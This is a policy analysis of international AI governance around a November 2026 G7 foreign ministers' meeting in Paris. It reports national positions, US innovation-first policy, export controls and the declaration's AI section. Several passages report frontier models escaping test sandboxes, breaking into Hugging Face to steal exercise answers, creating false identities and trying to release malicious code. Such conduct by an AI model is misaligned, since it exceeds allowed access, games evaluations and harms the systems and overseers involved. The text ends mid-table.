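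The governments were further apart. President Trump had called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" at the UN the day before (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an AP report. He added that Washington wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits.

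Kratsios had been blunter at the Council's debate in September 2025. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes him rejecting all attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI". The tone was friendlier in 2026, but the position was the same. The offer to allies may also have sounded less generous than he intended, because the Commerce Department had cut them off from two American models three months earlier.

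China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and forcing others to take sides, and he recommended open-source models. The recommendation was partly self-interested, since Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Such models are also hard to control, because nobody can recall them once they are downloaded. Still, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

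Barrot made the strongest call for regulation among the ministers whose remarks the agencies reported. He compared AI with the early atomic age and said that the international community "must now regulate AI". In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, he also urged states to write the rules together within the UN framework and build a global system of governance. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed that companies could not prevent a disaster on their own, but he planned to pursue a single set of global standards in the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any international dialogue to take place between governments and by consensus.

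### The G7 or the UN?

France and Canada worked through both the UN and the G7, which can coexist but suit different tasks. France asked for UN rules in September, and its own statement in October stressed the G7's "unique role" in coordinating like-minded countries on frontier AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed the Call, and the next day his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he was talking to G7 counterparts about an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

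The best argument for the G7 is that the United States takes part. American companies make the strongest publicly available models, and the US government rejects global governance of them. Yet American officials agreed to the May declaration and joined the October meeting. If they boycotted a UN body, it could set excellent standards but have no access to the models it most needed to test.

The G7 also has an advantage in confidentiality. A useful incident report explains how a model got out or which flaw it exploited, so an attacker could use it as instructions. OpenAI might tell seven allied governments about an unrepaired flaw in hospital software, but it would be foolish to tell a forum that includes Russia before the hospitals had installed the repair. The allies' trust has limits after June, but they are used to sharing this kind of information.

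The first argument for the UN is that the G7 does not include China or the countries that develop no frontier AI. Standards that bind only American and European developers would not stop someone from downloading a Chinese model. An escaped agent could shut down a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Lyon, but Kenya has no say in what the G7 decides. At the October meeting, officials from Kenya, India, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea joined the discussion on protecting minors but not the one on AI security.

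Unlike the G7, the UN Security Council can also adopt decisions that bind every UN member state. In practice this advantage is small for now, because any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision. The United States had told the Council that it wanted no new global structure, and Russia wanted national control.

Barrot's comparison with the atom shows that rivals can agree on inspections of a dangerous technology even during a cold war. But the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, began work only in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs. AI models are also harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because a model can be copied onto a few hard drives without removing the original. UN secretary-general António Guterres nevertheless urged states in November to create a global framework for AI safety within a year, according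 to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026).

Amodei's narrow agreements are probably the most realistic use of the UN. Washington and Beijing can both oppose AI-made biological weapons without accepting a regulator, though verifying a ban would be difficult. The G7 looks like a better place to start sharing incident warnings, because its members can begin without a treaty or Russia's consent. But this would not replace a direct line to Beijing, since the most dangerous misunderstanding about an escaped AI agent would be between governments that already expect the worst of each other.

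France had about ten weeks left in its G7 presidency when the digital ministers discussed the high-level group. After 31 December, the United States would hold the presidency and decide whether to convene such a group.

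## The session on AI with invited partners

The foreign ministers of five other countries and the director of the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, were due in Paris for parts of the G7 meeting. It is unclear whether any of them joined the session on AI. Lee reported that France had invited Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine to "some of the discussions", but did not specify which sessions each guest would attend. The German Federal Foreign Office also listed South Korea and the World Food Programme. Its list is probably more complete, since Germany's minister, Johann Wadephul, was about to meet the guests.

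### When and how the ministers discussed AI

The session probably took place on Monday 9 November. EconoTimes wrote the day before that Canada's foreign minister, Anita Anand, would lead talks on Ukraine, Haiti and AI on Monday. That timetable was at best partly right, because Ukraine's minister joined the session on Ukraine on Tuesday.

The ministers met in the Salon de l'Horloge, a state room in the French foreign ministry. AFP notes that governments have signed many treaties there. One was the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which fifteen countries renounced war.

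France had announced a single meeting on AI. The German ministry described its topic as the effects of AI on peace and security, which is the closest thing to a published question for the meeting. This description is broad enough to cover a gang that uses a chatbot to attack a hospital, an AI agent that escapes from a test, and an army that lets software choose its targets. Ministers could easily have talked past one another, with one worried about criminals and another about drones.

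They also had little time. If the session lasted 90 minutes, the seven ministers and the EU's foreign policy chief would have had about eleven minutes each, or about six with all six guests in the room. Six minutes is enough to read a prepared position and perhaps respond to one other speaker.

Lee mentions no outside experts or company heads among the expected speakers. Executives had spoken to the G7 leaders in Évian and to the Security Council in September, so their absence would have been a change. Companies did sign the Paris Declaration, but that was part of a separate meeting on AI that President Macron organised on 9 November.

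After the talks, Barrot confirmed that the G7 had discussed AI. He said the subject needed new coordination that included foreign ministers, according to Haberler's *Fransa Dışişleri Bakanı Barrot, G7'de yapay zeka için yeni koordinasyon istedi* (2026), a Turkish news report.

### Who came for what

Every guest had a reason other than AI to be in Paris. Some are easy to establish, while others have to be inferred from the joint declaration, which the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarises in *G7外相がパリで共同宣言* (2026).

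| Guest | Other business in Paris | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Session on support for Ukraine | Its minister joined that session on 10 November |
| Egypt and Saudi Arabia | Wars in the Middle East and the safety of shipping | The German Federal Foreign Office mentions their participation under this heading |
| Brazil and South Korea | Network of ports against drug trafficking | Inferred: they launched the network with the G7, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun |
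| World Food Programme | Food security | Inferred from the agency's work and the declaration's section on food |

France does not seem to have chosen these guests for their role in AI. If it had, it would probably have invited India, which hosted a global AI summit in February, or some of the smaller European countries that signed the Paris Declaration. Of the six guests, only South Korea has a large AI industry.

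In October France kept Brazil, Egypt and South Korea out of the digital ministers' discussion on AI security, and it may have done the same in November. But it had spent September arguing at the UN that the dangers of AI concerned every country, so excluding the Brazilian minister from the G7's discussion of them would have been awkward. Of the guests, South Korea is the most likely to have taken part and the World Food Programme the least likely.

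### The French case for involving foreign ministers

The G7's digital ministers were already working on AI, so France needed a reason to involve the foreign ministers. Barrot gave his most detailed reason in his October essay on the Security Council meeting.

His argument starts from the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models, none of which were supposed to have internet access. He says that between 9 and 13 July the OpenAI models entered Hugging Face, which he calls a Franco-American platform, to steal the answers to an exercise they had to solve, and that the Claude models created false identities and tried to release malicious code.

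Barrot concludes that models can act outside the limits their designers planned and are a real threat when they do. He is describing a loss of control, because nobody had told the models to attack anyone. France considered the risk serious enough for the UN Security Council.

The last step is weak. The police or the developer's regulator would normally handle stolen test answers and a break-in at a company, and calling these incidents a threat to international peace implies that they are comparable to a border war.

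There is, however, a precedent for using the phrase more widely. In 2014 the Security Council declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although nobody had started it deliberately, because the disease crossed borders and could destabilise whole countries. But Ebola had killed more than 2,000 people by then, while the known damage from the summer's accidents was to computer systems. France was asking governments to act on what the next accident might do. That seems reasonable, since a model that can break into Hugging Face can probably also break into a provincial water company, which has far fewer security engineers.

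Foreign ministries can also help obtain records after an accident. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and shut down a Brazilian electricity company, the records of what it did would be on the developer's servers in the United States. The electricity company is not the developer's customer, so it has no contract under which it could demand them, and the Brazilian government would have to ask the American one. A digital ministry could make the request, but embassies make such requests every week and know whom to call.

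Barrot wanted coordination on AI to include foreign ministers as well as digital ministers. He may have been thinking of the high-level group that the digital ministers had considered three weeks earlier.

In September he had demanded regulation, and in October he called it a slow but irreversible international effort. By November he was asking for coordination. He probably softened his language because of his audience, since a call for regulation would not have persuaded Marco Rubio, who had come to Paris with an innovation-first approach.

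The more firmly France insists that frontier AI is a security matter, the harder it becomes for France to object when Washington controls access to it. Governments restrict what they regard as security threats, as Washington did with two of Anthropic's models in June. Barrot does not address this problem in the opening argument of his essay.

France could answer that a shared danger calls for shared decisions, which was more or less Macron's argument in Évian. The United States could reply that allies do not share all their most dangerous weapons either. The disagreement is over whether a frontier model is more like a weapon, which is safer in fewer hands, or a vaccine, which protects people better when more of them have it. A model that finds software flaws, as Mythos does, is like both, because attackers can exploit the flaws and defenders can fix them.

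### What the G7 governments had to say

Canada had the most prominent part. In *La ministre Anand participera à la réunion des ministres des Affaires étrangères* (2026), Global Affairs Canada announced that Anand would lead the discussions on AI and three other subjects. The host chairs a G7 meeting, so "leading" probably meant introducing the subject. Her ministry wanted to use these discussions to show its partners ways to strengthen coordination and respond to threats together, which is close to what Barrot asked for afterwards.

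Canada also had more AI diplomacy under way than most of the others. It had signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and it signed the Paris Declaration on the day Anand was due to lead the discussion. She very likely mentioned common safety standards, though this is an inference from Canadian policy rather than a report of her remarks.

Germany had also signed the Call. Its Federal Foreign Office introduced AI as bringing both "opportunities and risks", then narrowed the topic to peace and security. The phrase "opportunities and risks" would suit almost any government, including the American one.

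Britain's position is on record from Macron's meeting instead. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), Britain still wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, as Ed Miliband had planned in September. Miliband may well have repeated this to his G7 colleagues.

The choice of the G20 affects the guests differently. Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Korea are full members and would help write the standards, as would China. Egypt and Ukraine are not members, and Ukraine would have to watch Russia negotiate rules on AI-assisted attacks. The G20 also works by consensus, which had been hard to reach in Atlanta. Miliband's approach would include more of the countries that matter but probably produce weaker standards.

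Japan was mainly interested in existing arrangements. The ministers kept the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started, in the joint declaration as a forum for further discussion.

Italy's most relevant contribution was on cyber defence. In the FCDO's text of the declaration, the ministers welcomed projects under the Tallinn Mechanism, which Italy chairs and through which donor countries help protect Ukraine's civilian computer networks. The mechanism is not about AI, but its members could act on a warning about a new AI-assisted attack because they already work with the people who would have to stop it.

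The European Union had its own coordination problem. Its foreign policy chief represented it among the foreign ministers, while officials elsewhere in the European Commission enforce the EU's AI Act, which places binding duties on developers of the most capable models. If an American model broke into a European network, the foreign policy chief would speak to the US government, while the officials enforcing the Act would speak to the company. Barrot's argument for bringing foreign ministers into the existing work therefore also applies within the EU.

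### What the invited countries wanted from AI policy

The guests had no say in the joint declaration, so if the Brazilian minister objected to something on AI, the declaration would not show it.

The invited governments had taken positions on AI before the Paris meeting. These positions are evidence of what the ministers would probably have raised, but not a record of what they said.

#### Access and capacity

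Brazil and Egypt belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes China, India and Russia. In July 2025, under Brazil's presidency, BRICS leaders adopted a statement on AI that put the UN at the centre of global governance and stressed access for developing countries. The United States had rejected global governance of AI at the UN, so a frank discussion in Paris would have included disagreement over global governance.

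Countries without a frontier laboratory may see a safety rule as another way of shutting them out. If the G7 let only vetted organisations use models as good at finding software flaws as Mythos, Egypt would want to know who would vet a hospital in Cairo and whether it could appeal against the decision. Egypt would also need people who could test a model, or it would have to trust an American or British assessment.

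Saudi Arabia can pay for AI more easily than it can get permission to buy it. Humain, the state-owned company the kingdom launched in 2025, relies on advanced American chips, which need export licences from Washington. The kingdom therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the Commerce Department, whatever it thinks of UN rules. South Korea is closer to the G7's position, since it makes many of the memory chips in AI data centres and co-hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2024.

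Countries without frontier laboratories do not all have the same interests. Egypt would gain a lot from a universal right of access, while Saudi Arabia might do better with a private arrangement.

#### Military use

In 2018, Brazil, Austria and Chile proposed talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. Egypt has also supported a ban. South Korea preferred a softer approach, and in 2024 it hosted a summit on military AI where about 60 governments endorsed a non-binding blueprint.

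Ukraine is in a different position because it is using drones in its war with Russia. Some carry software that keeps following a target after Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Ukraine has little reason to accept limits on such software while Russia develops its own.

However, a program that follows a tank can run on a cheap chip inside the drone and is not frontier AI. The ministers could have avoided the dispute by limiting themselves to the most capable general-purpose models. They seem to have done so, at least in writing, since Nihon Jiji Shimbun lists the declaration's AI section under the heading of frontier models.

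#### Attacks on infrastructure

The guests and the G7 probably had most in common on this issue. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. In 2012 a virus wiped the data from about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Both countries still have enemies who would like to repeat such attacks.

The hackers in Ukraine spent months inside the power companies' networks before they switched anything off. Few teams have the skill to do that work. A frontier model that did most of it in days would let the same team prepare many attacks at once, or let a much less skilled group try its first. Defenders could use a similar model to find the security holes beforehand, if they had access to one.

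Elsewhere in the declaration, the ministers showed what this kind of cooperation could look like. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that they wanted satellites, undersea cables and land networks to become more resilient, because each depends on the others. They encouraged countries to share information about incidents and cooperate on recovery exercises. Incident reporting would be harder for AI. A cable operator has a motive to report a cut, since it needs a repair ship and its customers have already noticed. But if a model briefly escapes from a test, the company that runs it might be the only one that knows, and reporting the escape could damage its reputation.

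### China's absence

China was not invited, and a G7 session with selected partners could easily look like the kind of clique the Chinese ambassador had warned against in September.

The guests would have made an awkward bloc, though. Brazil and Egypt had joined China in endorsing the BRICS position on AI. Organisations in any of the five countries can also download Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot withdraw. Such countries can still choose whose AI to use, which gives the G7 a reason to invite them that has little to do with safety.

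It is unclear whether Beijing reacted to the AI session in particular. Other parts of the declaration gave it stronger grounds for complaint. Nihon Jiji Shimbun points out that the ministers named China twice, once for supplying Russia with weapons, training and components, and once for its increasingly assertive activities east of Taiwan. The passage on AI does not name China.

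## The United States' innovation-first position

When Marco Rubio landed in Paris on Monday 9 November, he wrote on X that the ministers would focus on real accountability at the UN and on putting innovation first to secure the future of "superintelligence".

Translations of Rubio's post differ slightly. The Spanish-language report *Rubio espera un G7 centrado rendición de cuentas en la ONU* (ABC Color, 2026) says he hopes to promote an agenda for innovation, a phrase that could leave room for an equally important agenda for safety. The Russian-language report *Рубио заявил, что на встрече G7 обсудят работу ООН и развитие ИИ* (RIA Novosti, 2026) says he wants an approach that gives innovation priority. The Russian version is probably closer to what he meant, since the State Department wrote "innovation-first" in its own list of priorities after the meeting.

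The day before, as he left for France, Rubio had also posted that the United States would "press for greater burden sharing from our partners" in dealing with crises and instability, according to Free Press Journal's *'Global Security Demands Decisive Action': Marco Rubio Heads To France* (2026). The post did not mention AI. If he meant it to cover AI, Britain could have answered that its AI Security Institute already helps to test American models. But allies who share the work usually expect to share the decisions, and in June the United States had decided alone who could use two of Anthropic's models.

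Journalists seem to have learned little more from him. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump's foreign policy 'won't change' after election losses* reports his remarks to them on Monday night about Iran, Ukraine, the International Criminal Court and the midterm elections, but contains nothing on AI. His government's actions at home are therefore the best guide to what he meant by innovation first.

### Why the UN and AI shared a sentence

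Rubio's two items are easy to connect, though he may have meant them as unrelated. Solórzano (2026) explains in *Marco Rubio lleva al G7 debate sobre la ONU y la IA* that the Trump administration has criticised how the UN is run and wants it to close bodies and programmes that Washington considers unnecessary. An administration that thinks the UN already has too many bodies is unlikely to want a new one for AI, which the signatories of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models asked countries to explore in September.

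On 23 September, the day of the Security Council's meeting on AI, Rubio had already told journalists at the UN that Washington would never put international order above American interests, according to *International system 'broken' and US will continue to act alone, Rubio says* (Watkins, 2026).

In the General Assembly a day earlier, President Trump had rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). He said that the same people who had predicted everyone would be dead from global warming in 12 years were now predicting that AI would kill everyone.

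That is a poor argument, because an exaggerated climate forecast has no bearing on whether an AI model can break out of a test, as OpenAI's models had done in July. Trump did concede that "every major new technology brings challenges", but he objected mainly to who would deal with them.

The United States is willing to discuss AI with other governments, even rival ones. RTL Today reports that American and Chinese officials were working on a channel for AI concerns before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington that week. Such a channel lets two governments warn each other without giving anyone else the right to inspect their companies. The G7 is somewhere between a direct channel and the UN. It has no inspectors and cannot outvote the United States, so Rubio probably finds it easier to accept than the UN.

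### The word "superintelligence"

Rubio used "superintelligence" in the administration's sense, to mean AI of every kind. Trump announced the new name in his UN speech, arguing that "artificial" undersold the technology, and made it official in the executive order of 29 September. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*, so a law that covered a bank's credit-scoring program in August still covers it.

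The name had already caused confusion by the time Rubio reached Paris. RIA Novosti reported that Trump had suggested it for a new stage in the development of AI, which is closer to the name's usual meaning than to the administration's.

Diplomats could agree to the same wording and later discover that they understood it differently. A European minister who reads that Washington wants to secure the future of superintelligence could take it as a plan to build machines that outperform every human expert, while the American official who drafted the sentence might have been thinking of chatbots and weather forecasts.

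The new usage also makes it harder to discuss some campaigners' proposal to ban superintelligence but not ordinary AI. If the word covers both, the proposal sounds like a ban on all AI, including spam filters. There is no sign that Trump intended this, and he has renamed other things for less strategic reasons, such as when he renamed Lake Ontario "Lake America" in August during a trade dispute with Canada.

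### From the Paris summit of February 2025

The American position dates from the first weeks of Trump's second term. On the day he took office in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

Three weeks later, France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris together with India. About 60 countries, including China, signed its final statement, which called for AI that is inclusive, sustainable, safe and trustworthy. The United States and Britain did not sign.

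Their reasons were nearly opposite. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. Within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The US government did not publish a comparable explanation, but Vice-President JD Vance had made American thinking fairly clear at the summit. He said he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI rather than its safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

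Vance also said that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Google can easily afford an audit that costs a few million dollars, but a start-up with ten employees might have to close. On this view, executives who ask for regulation, as several did at the UN in 2026, may partly be asking for protection from smaller competitors.

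In July 2025 the White House set out this position more fully in *America's AI Action Plan*. It called for fewer rules at home and more exports of American AI to allies, to keep them from depending on rivals. It also complained that too many international bodies, including the UN and the G7, had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. The G7 had adopted its own code of conduct less than two years earlier, through the Hiroshima AI Process.

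As part of the plan, the White House also wanted federal experts to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. So the administration was never indifferent to dangerous AI, despite what Vance's tone in Paris suggested. It wanted American officials to work with the companies to identify the dangers, with few legal requirements.

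### Auditors, safety teams and early access

That approach had become more specific by the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, the same day as the order on the name, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump.

On 3 December the White House set deadlines, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

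The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are settled. This may simply be practical, because auditors need time to learn how a laboratory works. But how useful an audit is will depend on the standards. If they require a company to log what its AI agents do during tests, an auditor can ask for the log and check it for gaps, but an auditor will have trouble failing any company if the standards require only "appropriate oversight".

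The arrangement is voluntary and covers only the companies that join it. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six, though both develop AI models and run them for other companies.

The other part of the policy concerns unreleased models. In a June 2026 executive order, Trump called for a voluntary framework under which the government gets access to top models up to 30 days before release. Officials could use the time to check, for example, whether a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. If it can, they may ask the company to strengthen its safeguards or delay the release. The framework does not let them block it, because Trump stated in the order that he was not creating a licensing requirement.

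The government had other ways to stop a release. In June it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this is a licensing system in practice.

Outsiders can hardly judge how the AI testing framework works, because the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). In Paris, Rubio was therefore promoting an approach whose most important domestic instrument was partly secret.

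### The case for putting innovation first

Supporters of the American approach have good reasons to distrust early rules. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by use, such as screening job applications or scoring borrowers. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could screen applications, write software and discuss chemistry, so it did not fit a law organised by use. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they could finish the Act.

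EU lawmakers applied the strictest of these rules to the most capable models, which they identified by the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Biden had set the threshold for his reporting requirement at 10²⁶.

This measure soon began to miss capable models. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model learns from. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of Biden's. Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek used V3 to build R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics and programming.

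The EU foresaw some of this and allowed the Commission to change the threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk. The example is therefore better evidence against rigid rules than against all rules, although an official still has to notice the problem before correcting it.

The argument about China is that a model that finds software flaws helps whoever has it first. If an American company has one six months before any Chinese laboratory, American and allied banks can use those months to repair their systems. A rule that delayed the American model by six months would eliminate that lead without slowing Chinese laboratories. Even a short delay matters because the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

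Many countries will also build on whichever AI is good, cheap and available. If American models arrive late, a ministry in Jakarta may install a Chinese one, train its staff on it and keep using it for ten years. European governments may dislike depending on the United States, but most would prefer it to depending on China.

Slowing AI development also harms safety in some ways, because models help defenders and help researchers study how other models misbehave. Supporters of the innovation-first position can reasonably argue that a regulator who holds back a dangerous model may also be holding back the best tool for protecting against the previous one.

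A national government can act faster than an international body. The Commerce Department got Anthropic's models taken offline with only a letter, while such a body would have had to meet first.

### Export controls and unwritten rules

That example also supports the most awkward objection, which is that a government that puts innovation first had just made a company withdraw two of its industry's most advanced products. The EU had not done that under its AI Act, which Vance's colleagues regard as the model of overregulation.

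The administration could reply that innovation first is a rule for normal times, when companies can build what they like without asking permission, and that the government intervenes only when it sees a serious threat. The controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, while a licensing law might stay in force for years.

This is a fair defence of having emergency powers, but a weaker defence of how the government used them. The restaurant owner can read the hygiene rules beforehand, but Anthropic's letter gave no details of the danger, so other developers could learn little from it about avoiding the same treatment.

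For a company deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on a model, this kind of uncertainty can be worse than a strict rule. The company can budget for three specific tests required by law and set a launch date, but if an official may object for reasons it cannot foresee, it must plan for the possibility of losing part of the market at any time. Foreign customers must plan for the possibility of losing the product, which was Macron's complaint in Évian.

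Written rules would not remove the problem entirely, because no legislator can list every dangerous skill a future model might have. But the government could publish what it tests for and how a company can appeal, without revealing the tests themselves. It could do this under the voluntary framework, without a new law. The secrecy is therefore hard to justify even if one accepts the rest of the American argument.

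### Voluntary promises under competition

The other serious objection is that companies may break voluntary promises when keeping them becomes expensive. Suppose two American developers have each promised to give the government 30 days with a new model before release. One hands over its model in early March. A week later, its rival starts selling a slightly better model after only five days of government testing. The first company is now losing customers every day to a competitor that broke its promise, and its managers will start asking whether officials really need the other three weeks.

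Both companies might prefer that everyone wait 30 days, but neither wants to be the only one that waits. A law solves this by making both wait, whereas a voluntary promise leaves each to guess what the other will do.

Still, only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so they can watch one another closely, and an outside auditor might notice if one skipped a step. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive the public about their practices. But an auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, and a case about deceptive claims would end long after the company released its next model.

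The most convincing reply is that the promises are less voluntary than they look. Since June, every developer has known what the Commerce Department can do to a company that refuses. If Anthropic did refuse to fix or withdraw its model, as David Sacks said, the next company asked to do so will probably think longer before refusing.

This works, but it weakens the defence of the export controls. If the government intervenes only in rare emergencies, competition can gradually weaken the companies' promises during the long periods in between. A constant threat of intervention will make companies keep their promises, but it also subjects them to a regulator with unpublished rules. The administration will struggle to combine light regulation with strong leverage over the companies unless it writes down when it will use that leverage.

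### What a lead over China can do

A lead helps against misuse by a rival state, because defenders get the better tools first, but it does much less to prevent loss of control. The models that broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026 were American, and a two-year lead over China would not have made them safer.

The US government has a decent answer here as well. The company with the most advanced model is the first to see how such models fail. If an AI agent is going to escape from a test, the US government would rather it happened in California than in Hangzhou, where US officials could not call the developer and demand the records. Most of the other G7 governments would presumably agree, even after June.

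But that answer depends on how the companies use the lead. With a six-month lead over China, a company could add two months of testing before each release and still be four months ahead. An innovation-first policy does not make companies do this, and competition discourages it. A developer in San Francisco is usually competing with another in the same city, so it could be afraid to lose a week even if it were far ahead of every Chinese laboratory.

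Agreed rules could help the American strategy. If all American developers had to wait equally long, none would lose ground to another, and the country could use part of its lead to work on safety. The wait would have to be shorter than the lead, which is difficult to measure and may shrink. This proposal is much narrower than global governance, and a government worried about China could accept it without contradicting itself.

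### What a Democratic Congress could change

The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Newsday's *G7 talks in Paris to focus on unresolved global crises* (2026) reported that Rubio was likely to be asked whether American policy on AI and other subjects would now shift. It reported little sign of a shift. Trump's first major appointment after the election was Stephen Miller, a hard-line adviser, as chief of staff.

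Rubio expected the president to keep deciding foreign policy but conceded that Congress had a part in it through funding and oversight, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Canada's foreign minister, Anita Anand, called the future American approach an open question. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that elections also tend to change policy.

Rubio is mostly right about diplomacy. Congress cannot instruct Trump's G7 negotiators or make him sign the Paris Declaration. His administration will also choose the agenda and write the first drafts when the United States hosts the group in 2027.

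Oversight will be the Democrats' quickest tool. A committee can hold hearings and demand documents on the testing framework, including what officials ask of companies and what happens when one refuses. Allied governments would also learn from the public hearings. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and to be the subject of hearings and subpoenas.

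Legislation would change more but is harder to pass. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how far they go:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
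- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The last of these powers sharply conflicts with an innovation-first position. The power to block models is less of a departure, since the Commerce Department already found a way to block them in June. These bills would give that power a legal basis written for AI.

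Trump can veto any AI bill that Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judges that the election made strong AI legislation much more likely, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races. Republicans who lost over the Iran war have no obvious reason to change their minds about AI.

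Democrats could try to attach AI rules to a bill that Trump wants, such as the annual defence bill. He would then have to accept the rules or reject the whole bill. He might still veto it, as he did the defence bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode that veto nine days later.

Time is another limit, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in June 2027 and Trump signed it that month, these measures would start around December 2028, after the next presidential election.

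A US law requiring AI companies to report escaped models would probably help the allies more than a US signature on a G7 text in Paris, which could not compel OpenAI or Anthropic to report. The reports would cover many of the systems that Europeans use.

The Democrats' best opening may be the minimum standards under the White House Accord, which are due about four weeks after the new Congress meets. If the standards are any good, Democrats could copy them into a bill that makes them compulsory. If Trump opposed the bill, he would have to explain why rules that his own task force had set were too strict to be law.

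## What the joint declaration says about AI

The joint declaration covers AI under the sixteenth of its seventeen headings, after satellites and before economic security and critical minerals. It opens with long passages on Ukraine and the Middle East, and the AI section is probably much shorter.

Two news reports describe the declaration's passage on AI. Nihon Jiji Shimbun made its own translation of the English text and condensed the passage into two sentences. Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026) gives a briefer account in Turkish. Both are paraphrases, so they are good evidence of which subjects the ministers covered but weaker evidence of their exact wording.

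### Opportunities, attackers and further talks

According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the ministers acknowledged that frontier models offer opportunities for science and the economy. They also said that malicious state and non-state actors could misuse the models for cyberattacks and crime, and to acquire or strengthen chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive capabilities.

The phrase "acquire or strengthen" covers those seeking such weapons for the first time as well as governments that already have them. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin in 1995, had chemists and plenty of money but made an impure gas. A similar group might now ask a chatbot to identify its mistakes. North Korea already has nuclear weapons and would be more interested in improving them.

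AI matters much more for some of these weapons than for others. It probably helps least with a nuclear bomb, because the hardest part of building one is getting enough enriched uranium or plutonium. Explosives are a more common problem. Police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about them. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him only information that was already public, so the case is weak evidence about frontier models in particular.

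The ministers said they would continue discussions through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels. Haberler adds that they stressed the need for stronger security in AI governance. They may have meant to discuss security within the Hiroshima process, but this is a guess. Neither account mentions a deadline, a new group or a report back to the ministers.

The Hiroshima process is a slightly odd choice, because it deals mainly with what developers do, while the ministers were worried about attackers. The two overlap somewhat, since a developer can train its model to refuse questions about nerve gas and can protect the model from theft. Under the process's 2023 code of conduct, companies should assess weapons risks and secure their systems. But the code has no guidance for governments on how to respond once a hostile state has used a model to rob a bank. The foreign ministers have the Ise-Shima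 Cyber Group for questions like that, but it appears in neither report.

### What changed after May and October

Comparison with the digital ministers' declaration of 29 May and the French chair's statement of 20 October shows what the foreign ministers added and left out.

| | Digital ministers, May | French chair's statement, October | Foreign ministers, November |
|---|---|---|---|
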